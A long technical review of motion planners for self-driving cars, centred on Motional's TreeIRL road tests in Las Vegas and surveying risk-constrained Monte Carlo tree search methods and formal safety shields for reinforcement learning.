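TreeIRL, a planner from Hyundai's robotaxi company Motional, drove 268 miles in and around Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. Tomov and colleagues, who developed it, write that to their knowledge it was the first planner to use MCTS on public roads. They say all earlier MCTS planners for self-driving cars had been tested only in simulation, where traffic can be paused until the search finishes.

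An ordinary tree search returns one action. TreeIRL keeps 100 of the trajectories the search has explored and passes them to a neural network, which picks the one most like an expert human's driving. The search is mainly responsible for safety and progress, and the network for comfort. Leaving the final choice to the network makes the search easier, because it only has to find a good group of trajectories.

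### Learning a reward from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward from observed behaviour, rather than learning behaviour from a reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this saves the designer from specifying the reward by hand. That is attractive for driving, where it is hard to put numbers on how gently to brake or how much room to leave.

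*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a simulator experiment by Abbeel and Ng in which different demonstrations produced different driving styles. A planner trained on demonstrations can therefore pick up the demonstrators' bad habits too.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy method deals with this by treating the human's choice as partly random. Each candidate trajectory τ gets a score r(τ), and the probability that the human would choose trajectory τ* is

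$$P(\tau^*)=\frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_\tau \exp r(\tau)}$$

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network to increase P, the probability of the human's choice. The usual loss is −log P, which is 0.41 if the human chose the first candidate and 1.41 if they chose the second. TreeIRL multiplies this by (1 − P)^γ to concentrate training on the examples the network gets wrong. With γ = 2, the two losses become 0.05 and 0.80.

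Motional had used this method in an earlier planner, DriveIRL, described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022). DriveIRL generated 50 to 150 trajectories along the lane, with constant accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s². Its network scored them on features such as time-to-collision, distance to the car ahead and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

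The human's exact trajectory was a poor training target because the network can only choose among the generated candidates. Training instead on the candidate closest to the human's trajectory raised the comfort score in simulation from 0.55 to 0.84. Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed unsafe candidates before looking for the closest one. Without this step, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

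DriveIRL can also filter its candidates before scoring them. The filter simulates the ego vehicle following a candidate for 1 s and then switching to a backup policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all the other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 1.5 m, the filter discards the candidate. Tomov and colleagues call the version with this filter DriveIRL-Safe.

The weakness of both versions is the generator, which uses nearly the same set of accelerations in every scene. Most candidates are therefore unsuitable, and the filter may remove the few good ones. TreeIRL replaces this generator with a tree search and trains the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

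### What the search simulates

The search controls only the ego vehicle's speed and assumes that it stays on the centre line of its lane. Every 0.5 s it picks one of five jerks: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s³. It plans 8 s ahead, so there are 16 choices and about 150 billion possible sequences. It runs 400 iterations per decision.

Before the search starts, another network predicts how the surrounding vehicles will move. At each simulated step, the search picks a lead vehicle, which is the nearest one predicted to be ahead of the ego vehicle and within 2 m of its path. The search can therefore plan to slow down before a car in the next lane cuts in. But the predictions stay the same whatever the ego vehicle does, and the search uses only the most likely one for each vehicle. The lorry planner by Hoel and colleagues also relied on a single guess about each driver, although its simulated drivers reacted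 to the lorry.

The search also ignores the vehicles behind, so unlike the safeguard by Cao and colleagues, it cannot account for the risk that braking will cause a rear-end collision.

The reward subtracts small costs for jerk, acceleration and deviating from the speed limit. It has two collision terms:

$$10\,(v_{\text{lead}}-v_{\text{ego}})^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\,v_{\text{ego}}^2$$

The first applies when the ego vehicle reaches the position of the car ahead, and the second when it passes a red light or its destination. The penalty for hitting a car at a closing speed of 5 m/s is 250, while the penalty for driving 5 m/s below the speed limit is 0.5 per step. Plans in which the search foresees a serious collision therefore have almost no advantage over safer ones. The penalty for a bump at 0.5 m/s is only 2.5, but another term discourages getting within 2 m of the car ahead. Since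 each sequence of actions has one simulated outcome, the search leaves out rare reactions by other drivers instead of averaging over them.

After the last iteration, the program goes through the tree, most visited branch first, and collects the first 100 end points. The IDM extends each one to the full 8 s. Because the program finishes one branch before it starts the next, many candidates begin with the same actions. The search therefore largely determines whether the car slows down, while the scorer determines how. TreeIRL doesn't include DriveIRL's filter, so a candidate with a predicted collision could still reach the scorer.

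The available jerks also limit emergency braking. A car travelling at a steady 15 m/s needs about 39 m to stop using only these actions. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the limit in the search's model, would stop it in 16 m.

### Why the learned policy was left out

Tomov and colleagues had trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning, over 40 million simulated steps, and meant to use it in the search. It could supply the priors, play out the rollouts, estimate the value of new states and extend the finished trajectories. But the planner has to run at least ten times per second, which leaves 100 ms per decision. They timed different combinations on a laptop restricted to one processor thread, as on the car:

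| Priors | Evaluation of new states | Extension of trajectories | Time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network rollouts | Network | 912 |
| Equal | Network rollouts | IDM | 569 |
| Equal | Network's value estimate | IDM | 49 |
| Network | IDM rollouts | IDM | 46 |
| Equal | IDM rollouts | IDM | 10 |

At 15 m/s, a car travels almost 14 m in 912 ms. Network rollouts are slow because the program evaluates the network at every simulated step, thousands of times per decision, whereas the IDM is a short formula.

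Two of the combinations in the table use the network and still meet the limit, so speed wasn't the only reason to drop it. The network also made the car more cautious, with fewer collisions but less progress. Tomov and colleagues suspect this is because the network's input covers only the ego vehicle and the car ahead. It can't detect that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, so it learned to always drive cautiously. A network whose input covered more of the traffic might behave differently, but would probably be even slower.

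The comparison used 400 iterations for every combination, which puts the network at a disadvantage. Guidance helped the lorry most when the search was short. If search time is proportional to the number of iterations, 60 iterations with network rollouts would take about 85 ms, but it is unclear how well such a search would control the vehicle.

The planner used on the road therefore has two learned parts, the prediction network and the scorer, and no policy trained by reinforcement learning.

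### From the plan to the car

The trajectories need some correction before a car can follow them. Tomov and colleagues tried two programs for this, a simple smoother and Lab2Car, which Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) had developed at Motional. Lab2Car turns a rough trajectory into limits on where the car may be at each moment, then calculates a comfortable trajectory within those limits. DriveIRL's total time averaged 15 ms with the smoother and 73 ms with Lab2Car, and the slowest 1% of decisions with Lab2Car took more than 200 ms.

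Lab2Car made DriveIRL's driving more comfortable, but it made plain MCTS brake more harshly on the road. This is probably because MCTS starts each plan from the state its previous command should have produced. While Lab2Car was still calculating, the search ran several more times and increased the planned braking each time, so the plan already called for hard braking when Lab2Car caught up. A delay can therefore change how a planner drives even if each plan is sensible.

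In the final tests, the two DriveIRL planners used Lab2Car, while MCTS and TreeIRL used the smoother. Each planner got the program that suited it, but a comparison between TreeIRL and DriveIRL therefore reflects the combined effect of the search and the extra delay.

Lab2Car can also keep the car away from other road users, but Tomov and colleagues left this function off. Heim and colleagues had tested it with a planner that imitates human drivers. In 1,602 simulated scenes, it reduced the average number of front collisions per scene from 0.063 to about 0.01, although the car also covered much less distance. On a private track, the safety driver had to prevent two collisions without the function and none with it. DriveIRL might have needed far fewer takeovers in Las Vegas with the function on.

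### Results in simulation

The first test used nuPlan, an open-source simulator that replays recorded traffic around the ego vehicle. It covered 7,051 scenes of 20 s each, from human driving in the Las Vegas area. A second nuPlan test used 134 scenes in which a car cuts in at short distance. The third test ran 717 scenes, based on real events that had been difficult for Motional's vehicles, in a more detailed simulator that also runs the rest of the car's software.

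| | MCTS | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, 7,051 scenes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Collision rate, 134 hard cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort score, 134 hard cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Front collision rate, 717 detailed simulations | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Time above the speed limit per detailed simulation (s) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

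Collisions were too rare in the ordinary scenes of the large test to show a difference between the planners. In the hard cut-ins, TreeIRL had about 25 collisions and plain MCTS about 42, a difference of a little over two standard errors. DriveIRL-Safe had about 21, so its simple filter avoided collisions at least as well as the tree search, though with harsher braking.

A collision rate of 19% is high, since the human drivers in the recordings presumably drove through all of these scenes without colliding. But the replayed cars don't react to the ego vehicle, so some of the collisions might not happen in real traffic.

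These tests also show little sign that TreeIRL drives more like a human than its competitors. In the 7,051 scenes, its average distance from the human driver's trajectory was 3.75 m, compared with 3.82 m for plain MCTS and 3.53 m for DriveIRL. It began to brake 0.43 s later than the human, a longer delay than either of the other two had. TreeIRL also spent more time above the speed limit than plain MCTS did. The search's reward penalizes driving slightly too fast no more than driving slightly too slowly.

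### Takeovers in Las Vegas

On the road, the safety driver took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. Tomov and colleagues report the results in miles per takeover. Dividing the distances by these figures gives the counts:

| | TreeIRL | MCTS | DriveIRL-Safe | DriveIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 268.4 | 115.8 | 87.9 | 64.3 |
| All safety takeovers | 15 | 15 | 13 | 45 |
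| – behind a vehicle ahead | 0 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| – cut-ins | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| – traffic lights | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| – none of these | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Takeovers per 100 miles | 5.6 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 70.0 |

The "500+ miles" in the paper's abstract is the total for all four planners.

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL, but that figure fits only the failures that occurred while following another vehicle. DriveIRL had one such failure every 2.6 miles, while TreeIRL had none in 268 miles, about a hundred times that distance. Having no failures over that distance is also compatible with a rate of one every 90 miles, which would make the improvement about 35-fold. TreeIRL was about eight times better at traffic lights and about twelve times better across all takeovers, which is still a big improvement.

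Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers belong to none of the named categories, and the paper doesn't explain what caused them. TreeIRL had 4.1 of these uncategorized takeovers per 100 miles, compared with 3.4 for DriveIRL-Safe and none for DriveIRL. Its advantage over those two planners therefore comes entirely from the important situations that Tomov and colleagues chose to count separately.

TreeIRL and plain MCTS make the cleanest comparison because they share the same search and smoother and differ only in the scorer. TreeIRL had fewer than half as many takeovers per mile. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors if the takeovers were independent, so the scorer probably helped. However, although the planners drove similar routes, the traffic was not controlled, and some may have had easier conditions than others.

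It is harder to tell whether the scorer made the car safer or only made it feel safer. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers without the safety driver's intervention and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers are still a useful measure because passengers judge a car by how safe it seems. That is reasonable for a taxi service, but these figures do not give a collision rate.

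The test team on board noted jerky driving every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL and every 2.8 miles with plain MCTS, but the car's data contain a brake tap, a sudden change in braking, about every 1.1 miles with both. The team may have noticed jerkiness that brake taps don't capture. They may also have expected TreeIRL to drive better, and Tomov and colleagues don't say whether the team knew which planner was in control. By the car's data, DriveIRL had one case of mildly uncomfortable braking in 64 miles, while TreeIRL had one every 16 miles. This contradicts Tomov and colleagues' claim that the road results favoured TreeIRL on every measure.

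### The gap between simulation and road

DriveIRL had less than twice as many front collisions as TreeIRL in the detailed simulations, but twelve times as many takeovers per mile on the road. Tomov and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on simulation alone and recommend early road tests of several planners.

The advice is sensible, but the two figures measure different things. Drivers take over in many situations that a simulator wouldn't count as collisions, and a planner that regularly brakes a little late will cause frequent takeovers. It would be fairer to test the simulator on how well it predicts takeovers.

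The comfort ranking also changed. DriveIRL had fewer brake taps than TreeIRL in the detailed simulations, but more than twice as many per mile on the road. Tomov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety drivers, whose sudden braking during takeovers counted against the planner's comfort. If so, part of TreeIRL's lead in comfort comes from having fewer takeovers.

Short road tests can also be misleading. In their first tests on the Las Vegas Strip, Phan-Minh and colleagues recorded two takeovers for undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles without the filter and none in 6.9 miles with it. Tomov and colleagues consider their own results consistent with these. But at the later rates, there would have been about six takeovers in the test without the filter and about one in the test with it. The planners had also changed by then.

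### Since September 2025

TreeIRL can't steer, so it can't change lanes, which is the manoeuvre most of the earlier planners were built for. Tomov and colleagues plan to add lane changes, but expect that searching over steering as well as speed would take too many iterations with the IDM as a guide. They would need a learned policy instead, and would have to make it fast enough. They also suggest averaging over several predictions for each vehicle, or using simulated drivers that react.

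The latest version of the paper is the one Tomov and colleagues submitted on 16 September 2025, and nobody seems to have tested the planner independently. Motional's *Put to the Test* announces safety reviews by Hyundai, Uber and the certification company TÜV SÜD, but these cover the company's driverless operation as a whole.

That operation has grown considerably. Motional removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas robotaxis on 2 December 2026, at first in a limited area, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the preceding pilot covered more than a million miles.

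Those miles should not count as evidence for TreeIRL. Chea (2026), in *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*, reports that Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, told the Korean press about a move from a classic design to large driving models, aiming for a system that learns the whole task from sensors to driving decisions. Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot* also attributes the robotaxi's driving to such models. Neither account mentions a tree search, so it isn't clear whether the cars that now carry passengers use any part of TreeIRL.

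## Tree searches with a limit on risk

Unlike TreeIRL's search, ordinary MCTS can simulate many futures for the same plan. But it compares actions by their average return, and rare crashes can have little effect on that average.

If an action leads to a crash 1% of the time, 100 independent simulations contain no crash with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The search would need about 300 simulations of that action for a 95% chance of at least one crash. In practice it needs more, because progressive widening makes the simulations return to the same few next states.

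More simulations don't help if the average return is the wrong measure. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one action that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so MCTS does not favor the safe one.

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes importance sampling, which makes rare crashes more likely to appear in the simulations. It makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and gives each simulation with that behaviour less weight. Suppose the driver behind fails to brake 1% of the time. If the simulator raises this to 20% and gives each failure a twentieth of its usual weight, the expected result stays the same, but 100 simulations will almost certainly include a failure. *Hi-Drive* (2024) uses such weights in a driving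 planner to compare candidate trajectories after a tree search. The method requires the designer to know beforehand which behaviour is dangerous.

### Limits on average cost and on the worst outcomes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps danger separate from reward. It adds a cost C to the usual MDP and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit ĉ:

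$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \hat c$$

If a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and there is no discounting, ĉ = 0.001 allows one collision in 1,000 drives. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty. Many algorithms then find the penalty, λ, automatically. They maximise R − λC, raising λ when the expected cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. This still requires measuring the collision rate, which is slow when collisions are rare.

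*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this idea to traffic, with a limit on the risk predicted several steps ahead, but it trains a policy instead of using a tree search. When its world model predicts that an action is likely to cause a collision, the program adds random noise to the action, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

A limit on expected cost can still allow a rare disaster if most drives cost nothing. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of only the worst outcomes:

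$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Here Z is the total cost, and VaR_u is the smallest cost that a share u of outcomes doesn't exceed. With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. Suppose plan A always costs 0.2, while plan B costs 10 in 2% of drives and nothing in the rest. Both cost 0.2 on average, but the CVaR is 0.2 for A and 2 for B.

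If a collision has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the collision probability p, because CVaR at α = 0.9 equals 10p as long as p is below 10%. CVaR becomes useful when costs vary in size, for example with the speed of the impact.

### Pruning with a trained safety critic

Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, estimate the danger of actions before the planner is used. They assume the designer has two simulators, a fast but crude one for the search and a slow but accurate one for training. They run MCTS in the accurate simulator with many values of λ, which produces both careful and reckless behaviour. Several neural networks, which together form the safety critic, learn from these data to predict the future cost of each action.

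The planner differs from ordinary MCTS only when it expands the tree. For each new action, it adds the critic's discounted prediction to the discounted cost already incurred on the path to it, and prunes the action if the sum exceeds ĉ. Hoel and colleagues also removed dangerous actions, but with a handwritten rule.

If the networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the planner ignores them and keeps the action. C-MCTS therefore acts like ordinary MCTS in unfamiliar situations, where the critic is least reliable. With a strict threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most predictions and exceeded the cost limit, but with a threshold of 0.5 it stayed within the limit. For a car, pruning the uncertain actions would be more cautious, although it might leave no actions to choose from.

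Parthasarathy and colleagues sketch a proof that training ends with a planner that stays within the limit. If the critic overestimates a cost, the planner avoids the action, which is safe but may be overcautious. If the critic underestimates a cost, the planner eventually takes the action in the accurate simulator, and the next round of training corrects the prediction. The proof assumes that correcting one prediction doesn't make others worse, which may not hold for neural networks. The result also applies only to the average cost in the training simulator.

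C-MCTS was tested on small benchmark problems, not on driving. In Rocksample, a rover on a grid collects valuable rocks with a limited number of sensor measurements. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 iterations per decision. CC-MCP, an earlier method that adjusts λ during the search, earned 9.83 with about a million iterations. These counts exclude the simulations needed to train C-MCTS.

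The second problem tests what happens when the planner's generative model is wrong. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid in which wind pushes it downwards with probability 0.3 on some squares. The planner's model had no wind, and the critic's training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. C-MCTS took the route away from the wind and never entered an unsafe square in 100 episodes, while CC-MCP sometimes took the windy route and entered unsafe squares. The critic can compensate for a bad planning model, but only if its own simulator is good. When Parthasarathy and colleagues trained it with a sensor model that was wrong by up to 32.5%, it relied too heavily on the sensor, and the rover broke the cost limit more often than with a smaller error.

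Stopping the search early mainly lowers the reward, because the critic is already trained. In Rocksample, the average cost stayed below the limit at every search budget tested. Planning less far ahead during training did more harm, because the critic then learned the costs of a poorer policy and the planner exceeded the limit.

### Bounding the worst outcomes

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, put the limit on CVaR and apply it during the search. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a result holds to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a single kind of cost, their first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, selects the action with the largest

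$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\beta_R\,b-\lambda\left(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a)+\beta_C\,b-B\right),\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

B is the remaining risk budget, and λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds it. The term b is the usual exploration bonus, but here it raises the estimated risk of rarely tried actions as well as their estimated reward. The proofs set both coefficients of b to √2, so once λ exceeds 1, the added risk outweighs the added reward and the search avoids the actions it has tried least. This caution may keep the search from finding a safer action.

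The guarantee is that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit τ, the true CVaR is at most τ + ε with probability 1 − δ. For one kind of cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, every node inside the tree must have at least this many visits:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\beta_C^2}{(1-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For α = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires about 148,000 visits per node. The lorry planner ran only 2,000 iterations per decision for its whole tree, and TreeIRL ran 400, so the guarantee doesn't cover a search that has to stop after a fraction of a second. CVaR-MCTS also penalizes risky actions instead of pruning them, so it can still choose one if λ is too low.

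The proof is also open to doubt, because it assumes the simulations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. In a tree search, later choices change as the search learns. The proof also equates the number of samples with the number of planning steps, though the two are different. Trinh and colleagues point out that CVaR guarantees for fixed distributions don't carry over directly to MCTS, and they prove a bound that accounts for this change. With n simulations, the error in their estimate at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

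Their bound applies to a different target, which takes the CVaR at every step instead of once for the total. If the CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes at each of two steps, the result depends on about the worst 1% of futures. Their algorithms reduced catastrophic outcomes on planning benchmarks.

Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace CVaR with a measure that weights each cost exponentially:

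$$\text{ERM}_\beta(Z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right]$$

A larger β gives bad outcomes more influence. In a simulation of a robot packing groceries, raising β from 1 to 25 reduced the accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. The proof also allows for changing distributions, but its error bound contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. If R = 1, this factor is about 7 for β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 25. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the search worked well at 5,000 iterations.

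Zhang and colleagues propose a second algorithm, W-MCTS, to account for errors in the generative model. It considers every distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one and uses the worst CVaR among them. In practice, this adds a margin of L_C ε₀/√N(s) to the estimated CVaR, where L_C = 1/(1 − α) and ε₀ sets how much error to allow for. According to their theorem, 95% confidence requires ε₀ of at least 1.36. With α = 0.9 and a limit of 0.2, a node then needs about 4,600 visits before any action can satisfy the limit, even if no simulation has incurred any cost.

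The margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often, which makes sense if each visit brings new data about the real world. But if the planner uses a fixed simulator that leaves out distracted drivers, another thousand simulations shrink the margin without making the simulator more accurate.

This is the only one of the three methods that its developers tested on driving. Zhang and colleagues used Highway-env, a simple two-dimensional simulator in which the other cars follow the IDM, and ran each algorithm 30 times in four environments. The table shows the results for two of these environments.

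| | Highway: reward | Highway: cost | Highway: CVaR | Intersection: reward | Intersection: cost | Intersection: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.405 | 0.593 | 0.724 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 | 0.520 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.738 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.807 | 0.181 | 0.270 |

W-MCTS was best on every measure in all four environments, but it isn't clear whether it kept to the limit. The limit on the total cost of a 20-step plan was 4, or 0.2 per step. If the CVaR figures are totals, even plain MCTS was far below the limit. If they are averages per step, both new algorithms exceeded it in every environment.

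A limit of 4 would also be very loose, since a crash costs only 1. The cost includes lesser faults such as leaving the lane, and the results don't list collisions separately. The table shows no trade-off between safety and progress. Reward and cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for all seven algorithms in all four environments, so they measure nearly the same thing.

### Searching only paths that satisfy a rule

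*Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) uses a rule instead of an estimate of risk. The designer writes the rule in formal logic, such as "never touch a ghost" in the video game Pac-Man, and the program applies it in two places. Selection advice limits which actions the search may choose in the tree, and simulation advice limits the rollouts to paths that satisfy the rule.

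For selection, the program uses a logic solver to check whether Pac-Man has a safe reply to every possible move of the ghosts, then to every move after that, and so on. One safe path from an action isn't enough, because Pac-Man may escape by going left if the ghost goes up, but lose if the ghost goes the other way. The check ignores probabilities, so a move with a 1% chance counts as much as a likely one, and the rare crash from the start of this section can't be missed.

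MCTS keeps its usual guarantee if the selection advice can be enforced whatever the environment does and doesn't exclude the optimal actions. The second condition holds if the penalty for losing is large enough. Under this guarantee, the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n, where n is the number of iterations, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero as n grows.

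The tests used only Pac-Man, with 100 games per setting. The table shows the percentage of games won. A chasing ghost moves towards Pac-Man 90% of the time.

| | Small grid, four random ghosts | Small grid, one chasing and three random | Large grid, four random ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| With selection advice | 25 | 16 | – |
| With simulation advice | 71 | 27 | – |
| With both | 85 | 33 | 95 |
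| Human players | 44 | 24 | – |

Even with both kinds of advice, Pac-Man lost 15% of the games against random ghosts and 66% of those with the chasing ghost. To save time, the solver checked only three steps ahead, while the search looked ten ahead. If no action was safe for three steps, the program had no backup policy; it dropped the selection advice and allowed every action.

Simulation advice helped most, probably because plain MCTS used random rollouts, in which Pac-Man often runs into a ghost whatever his first move. But this kind of advice would be risky in a car, because the sampler discards every rollout that ends in a collision, even if the ghost caused it. An action that often leads to a collision after the third step can therefore look as good as a safe one.

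The three-step check still holds if the generative model has the wrong probabilities, but it fails if the model leaves out a move. Stopping the search early doesn't weaken the check, because the check runs each time the search selects an action. With fewer iterations and samples, the win rate with both kinds of advice fell from 85% to 76%.

That faster version took 5 s per move on a laptop, fifty times the 100 ms available to TreeIRL. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues expect better code and parallel computing to make real-time use possible. A shield computed in advance could also supply the selection advice. But a ghost has at most four moves, while a human driver can brake, accelerate and steer by any amount. The more of these moves the rule has to cover, the fewer manoeuvres it will permit. The reachable-set benchmark of Cao and colleagues had this problem and ruled out most lane changes.

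## Shields with proofs and backup manoeuvres

The Pac-Man program dropped its safety advice whenever no action was safe for three steps. A shield with a proof has to prevent this by keeping the vehicle out of every state with no safe way forward. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by solving a game before the vehicle sets off. Model predictive shielding instead checks during the drive whether one simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, would still work.

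### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A program learns when to open the inlet valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. Up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

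The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always" and X means "in the next time step", which here is one second:

$$G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level}<100)\ \wedge\ G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)$$

The last part requires a valve that is closed now and open in the next second to stay open for two more seconds. A matching condition applies when the valve closes. LTL can also express goals such as "the car eventually arrives", but these shields enforce only safety rules, whose violations always show up after a finite time.

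The designer also writes an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do. For the tank, it contains the possible flow rates but no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater.

A program then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment chooses what happens and the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it breaks a rule. The game for the tank has 602 states. The standard solution starts with the set of all states in which the system has broken no rule. It removes every state where the environment has a move after which no action can keep the system in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can obey the rules forever.

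The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region. It therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a rule and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. This holds during and after training, whatever the learning algorithm does, but it depends on three assumptions:

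- The environment is a Markov decision process.
- The abstraction covers everything that the environment can do.
- The system starts in the winning region.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far, the action would create a risk of breaking a rule and no later choice could remove that risk. The shield is therefore overcautious only if the abstraction is. For example, if the abstraction allows any neighbouring car to swerve at any moment, the shield will not let the car drive beside another.

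Removing the swerve from the abstraction makes the shield less cautious, but then the guarantee no longer covers a driver who does swerve. Worse, if an observation contradicts the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. This is logically sound, since the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction. But if the abstraction excluded wrong-way drivers on a motorway, the shield would stop restricting the car's actions when one appeared. A real vehicle would need a separate response for that case, such as braking.

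### Too many states

Traffic gives a much larger game than a tank with one valve. Suppose the designer divides each lane of a 200 m stretch of three-lane road into 2 m cells, and the speed range from 0 to 40 m/s into 20 steps. Each car then has 6,000 possible states, and three cars together have 216 billion. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

A shield can use a simplified model that leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule. The computation required then depends on this model and the rule, not on the full environment in which the policy learns. Pranger and Könighofer also compute the risk of every action once, before training, and store the results. The user has to write a function that converts each observation into a state of the simplified model, and this conversion can go wrong too.

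Another response is to use the shield only where the policy needs it. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines shielding with neural network verification. According to Pranger and Könighofer, this approach uses verification to identify the regions where a network could choose unsafe actions, and activates the shield only there. This approach helps most when the policy is already safe in most situations.

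### Shields that allow some risk

Classical shields ignore probabilities, so they treat a one-in-a-billion event like a likely one. Because almost anything could happen in traffic, such a shield might never let the car drive. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing actions that carry a small risk.

The simplest shields limit the risk of each action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common version, the δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. If some action has no risk, the δ-shield blocks every action that has any, as a classical shield would. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed threshold instead, and in one code example they allow a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.

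δ-shields limit the risk of each action but not of a whole drive, because the policy can take the maximum allowed risk at every step. Heck and colleagues point out that these shields therefore guarantee no particular level of safety.

They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. In a driving version of their example, a car reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. At each junction it can take a safe action or a dangerous one that always causes a crash, and the limit on the total crash probability is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action only at the first junction meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only at the second. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged has to allow the dangerous action at both junctions, so it also allows a policy that takes the dangerous action at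 both and always crashes.

The difficulty is that the shield sees only the junction that the car reaches, while the limit also depends on what the policy would have done at the other one. Heck and colleagues propose several ways to deal with this:

| Shield | Assumption about the unseen futures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The policy acts as dangerously as possible | Keeps to the limit, but in tests allowed the same actions as a classical shield |
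| Optimistic | The policy acts as safely as possible | Blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, with a weaker guarantee |
| Saturated | None; the shield commits in advance to a set of allowed policies | Keeps to the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it |

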